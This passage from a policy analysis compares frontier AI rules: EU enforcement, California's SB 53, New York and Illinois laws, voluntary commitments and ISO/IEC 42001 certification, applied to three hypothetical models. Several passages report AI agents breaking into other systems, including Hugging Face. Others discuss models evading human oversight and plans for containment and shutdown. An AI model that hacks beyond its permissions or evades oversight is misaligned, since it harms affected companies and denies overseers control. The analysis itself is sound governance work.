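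The complaint is more persuasive for a company like Model B's developer, which has far less revenue than Model C's developer to cover the fixed costs of compliance but may be too large to qualify for the Code's relief for small firms. But much of the work, such as testing whether a model gives help with weapons, is worth doing whatever the company earns. The fairest relief would be for regulators to let the developer use simpler tests where those tests can clearly rule out a risk, and to accept its argument that the model doesn't pose systemic risk if the results support it.

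Civil society groups have the opposite complaint. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

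The Commission's spokesman replied that "the AI Act is fully enforced". The lack of fines so far is weak evidence against this, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks the proceedings still led platforms to take the rules more seriously.

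The objection about verification is harder to answer, since the Commission cannot check many claims with 36 evaluators. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but the AI Office could start smaller, by repeating a random sample of each company's tests. If a company reports 40 test results and 4 are seriously wrong, repeating 10 of them gives a 70 percent chance of finding at least one error. A company that knows this has a reason to check all 40 before it sends them.

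## How US state laws and voluntary commitments compare

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking them. California sets no risk tiers and does not approve the ones that companies set. The law also gives no official the European Commission's power to test a model and challenge the tier its developer chose. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to the wording of the Canadian Code, but this is a statement of intent that is not repeated in any of the law's duties.

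### What SB 53 requires

According to the text of the law from the California State Assembly, a framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
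- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight

The thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a single tier at any height would satisfy the second item.

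All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyber attack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. If Model C's agents stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated thefts, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold.

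The definition does include a good baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard information that is available in a similar form from another source, as long as that source is not a foundation model. The developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a competitor's chatbot, which prevents the gradual lowering of standards that competitor clauses allow.

Smaller frontier developers, those with a covered model but revenue below the threshold, have only some of the duties:

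| Rule | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | No | Yes |
| Published framework, with a review every year | No | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
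| Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against certain employees | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for Model C's developer, and the EU's maximum fine for that company is 600 times as high. SB 53 does not specify how to count a violation that lasts for months, so the total could be larger. Even so, the company would probably worry more about the lawsuit than the fine. A smaller frontier developer faces no civil penalty under this part of the law, even if it fails to report a critical incident.

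The whistleblower rules are stronger. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If a covered employee is dismissed after such a report and sues, she need only show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

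However, covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not protect reports of a danger that involves no rule violation.

Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through the anonymous channel, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter. That could make staff concerns harder to ignore. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the channel covers the same narrow subject as the rest of the law, so a concern about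 an ordinary break-in might not qualify.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain serious risks. Later amendments replaced that approach with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by a Washington research centre, notes that legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. It calls the loss of whistleblower protection a missed opportunity because it is inexpensive and gives early warning.

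Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. The act keeps California's list of subjects for developers' frameworks.

| Rule for large developers | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
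| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes, from January 2027, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

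The Illinois penalty figures are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Governor Hochul gave the same amounts for New York when she signed the RAISE Act. She also announced an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The disclosure statement gives Illinois some leverage that California lacks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement and has paid the fee. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

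Under the bill, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess whether the company has given senior staff real authority over safety. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

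The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose the framework for Model C sets the cyber-attack tier at 95 percent instead of 60. The auditor would confirm that the company tested the model, compared the score with 95 and followed its release procedure, but would not have to judge whether a 95 percent tier is adequate. The auditor would still catch a developer that ignored its own rules, and neither California nor New York requires an independent check for that.

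There may not be enough qualified auditors by 2028. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Accountants know how to test internal controls, and a few research groups know how to test models, but these audits require both skills. California has begun to work on the supply of auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. They create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (StateScoop, 2026).

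### Trust, verification and vague promises

Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and commissioned a study of what should replace it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) explains the reasoning: a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check and use for later laws.

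Bailey (2026) makes a similar argument in *Regulating the Frontier*, a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The history of the thresholds supports him, since a legislature that wrote a hacking score into law in 2025 would probably have had to replace it by now.

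SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. California can read what a company publishes, receive its confidential summaries, hear from whistleblowers and sue, but it cannot demand to test a model. Developers must describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. CSIS found that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to retain an outside auditor, then removed it before the final vote. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They advise California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say that how detailed frameworks should be is one of the choices the state must make early.

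That choice matters because a vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one. Suppose Model C's developer makes ten precise promises and has a 5 percent chance of breaking each of them in a given year. If the breaches are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of breaking at least one and becoming liable. A competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" has almost no chance of breaking its framework, even if it takes less care. The more careful company is then more likely to be penalized because its promises are specific. An Illinois audit could make this worse, since the developer must publish the auditor's account of each material departure from its framework, and a vague framework contains few specific commitments to depart from.

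SB 53 offers some protection against this. The penalty also applies to a developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, so the Attorney General could argue that a document with no real thresholds is not compliant because it does not describe how the company sets them. But the law requires developers to describe an approach, and a court might accept "our safety team decides case by case" as a description. Until somebody brings such a case, companies can only guess how much detail they need.

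A company can also change its promises, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification. Model C's developer could therefore raise its cyber-attack tier on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because the transparency report due at release would have to summarise the risk assessment. Still, it would be better to require companies to publish a change before it takes effect, at least when it weakens a safeguard.

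California could require developers to define their risk tiers precisely without setting the tiers itself. For each threshold, a developer would have to name the test, the score, the safety margin and the action that follows. Every company would then run the same risk of a provable breach, and outsiders could compare the companies' thresholds. This would not answer ARI's objection that those who gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, because a company could still choose a precise threshold that its models will not reach for years. A regulator would need the power to reject such a threshold or set a minimum.

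### What California and Congress may do next

California's government now wants that power. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which four outside experts had advised. They go well beyond SB 53, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

- The state, not companies, would set baseline safety standards.
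- Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have verified plans for containing or shutting down a model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

These are recommendations, and SB 53 will not change until the legislature acts on them. They also reverse a trend away from compulsory shutdown. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, CSIS concluded that the measure had lost support, based on its inclusion in SB 1047 and its absence from newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The governor's announcement cites the summer's break-ins, which came after that analysis, as a reason for the change.

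As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared, the SAFE AI Act was still a draft. The FRONTIER Act is before the House of Representatives, and the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* cites it as H.R. 9925. It is unlikely to pass soon. Duball reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

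A federal law could also override the state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court. Patrick McLaughlin of the Hoover Institution warns of a "50-state tollbooth problem", in which each state adds its own obstacle. For frontier models that problem is small so far, because a developer can use nearly the same framework in all three states. Replacing the state laws with a weaker federal law, or with none, would remove the only binding US requirements for Model C's developer to publish and follow a framework.

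### Four voluntary commitments

International and federal voluntary commitments cover some of what Congress has not legislated on. The G7 governments agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023, a month after Canada launched its own code. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including assessing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on a model's limits, and investing in security. Organisations are meant to apply them in proportion to risk, but the code sets no thresholds. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting system in which companies answer a common questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true.

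The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more specific. Companies promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. SB 53 has no equivalent to this last promise and lets a developer decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold. CSIS counts 20 signatories, including Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

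The Seoul commitments led many companies to write frameworks, but a tracker by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B− for keeping the commitments and every other leading developer a C or worse, according to CSIS. Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause, the part of its policy closest to the strictest Seoul commitment. California's legislature cited the inconsistency of voluntary reporting as a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

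President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light, with "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, use outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

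These four layers resemble the EU Code's division of responsibilities but are much less detailed. A company that took the accord seriously would need something like a risk executive and internal audit, which many of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed left out. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

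The Paris Call, which Canada joined on 9 November, is also loosely worded. As The Next Web reported, it promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

| Commitment | What it asks for | Who joined | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Eleven actions, with public answers to an OECD questionnaire | Companies that choose to report | Nothing in the code |
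| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published framework, with a promise to stop at intolerable risk | 20 companies | Nothing, apart from poor grades from outside groups |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No enforcement mechanism |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Some outside testing, early warnings and shutdown when things go wrong | Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta | No penalty |

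Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for deceiving consumers. Basu points to the accord's vague reference to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for stricter rules. The chief executives of two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the accord a start.

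Breaking a voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells customers that independent experts evaluate its models, a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive under ordinary consumer law. California's case against OpenAI relies on a similar statute against unfair business practices, and OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Here too, courts can use a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so companies have the same reason to keep their voluntary commitments general.

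The voluntary commitments are most useful as a preview of later rules. In Seoul in 2024, developers voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and by 2026 California law required it. Outside evaluation may also go from promise to requirement, starting with the White House accord and continuing with Illinois's audits and California's November recommendations. A developer planning its compliance budget could reasonably treat what several commitments share as an early version of the law.

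### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

A company can back up its own commitments by having an outside body certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. It suits companies of any size, including those that use AI but don't develop it.

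The company first decides which parts of its business the system covers. It then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks and their effects on people, and chooses controls to address them. The standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, incident reporting and suppliers, and the company must justify leaving any out. After an internal audit and a management review, an independent certifier examines the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

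Certification is probably the most useful option for Model A's developer. No frontier law covers the firm, but its customers want to know that it handles their documents carefully, and with a certificate they would not each need to send their own questionnaire. Certification would also give the firm most of what a risk management framework should include under the Canadian Code: written policies, trained staff, and named people responsible for each task.

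The certifier examines the company's processes and does not have to test what the model can do, so a certificate does not show that a model is safe. Because each company sets its own risk criteria, two certified developers could reach opposite decisions about the same score on a hacking test. The certificate may also cover only part of the business, so a buyer should check whether its scope includes the model on sale. In the EU, the certificate does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised European standard would.

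Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 but took at least six months to find the break-in of January 2026. The certifier may still have been right, because the standard requires a company to monitor its AI but doesn't set a minimum for how much the monitoring must catch. For Model C, a certificate would be much weaker evidence than the results of a staged break-out or an assessor's report on the monitoring system.

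### The three models under four regimes

The table assumes that all three models are on sale in California and the EU.

| Regime | Model A (internal document work) | Model B (public chatbot) | Model C (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Code, if the developer signs | 12 measures for the developer | All 18 measures | All 18 if the developer runs it for the public; 14 if it runs it only for companies |
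| EU AI Act | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | The same, plus systemic-risk duties unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no such risk | The same, plus systemic-risk duties |
| California's SB 53 | No duties | No duties | All duties of a large frontier developer |
| White House accord | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies only if the developer is one of the six signatories |

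The regimes differ most for Model B. If the firm sold the chatbot only in the United States, none of these four regimes would require the firm to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents or secure the model, although the chatbot's fraud risk would be the same.

Model C's developer has overlapping duties, but it can reuse much of the work. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document such as a system card, and the evaluations behind an EU Model Report could also support the summary California requires. The developer would still need separate incident procedures because the definitions and deadlines differ.

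For Model A, privacy law and the firm's customer contracts will do more to prevent document leaks than any rule written for frontier models.
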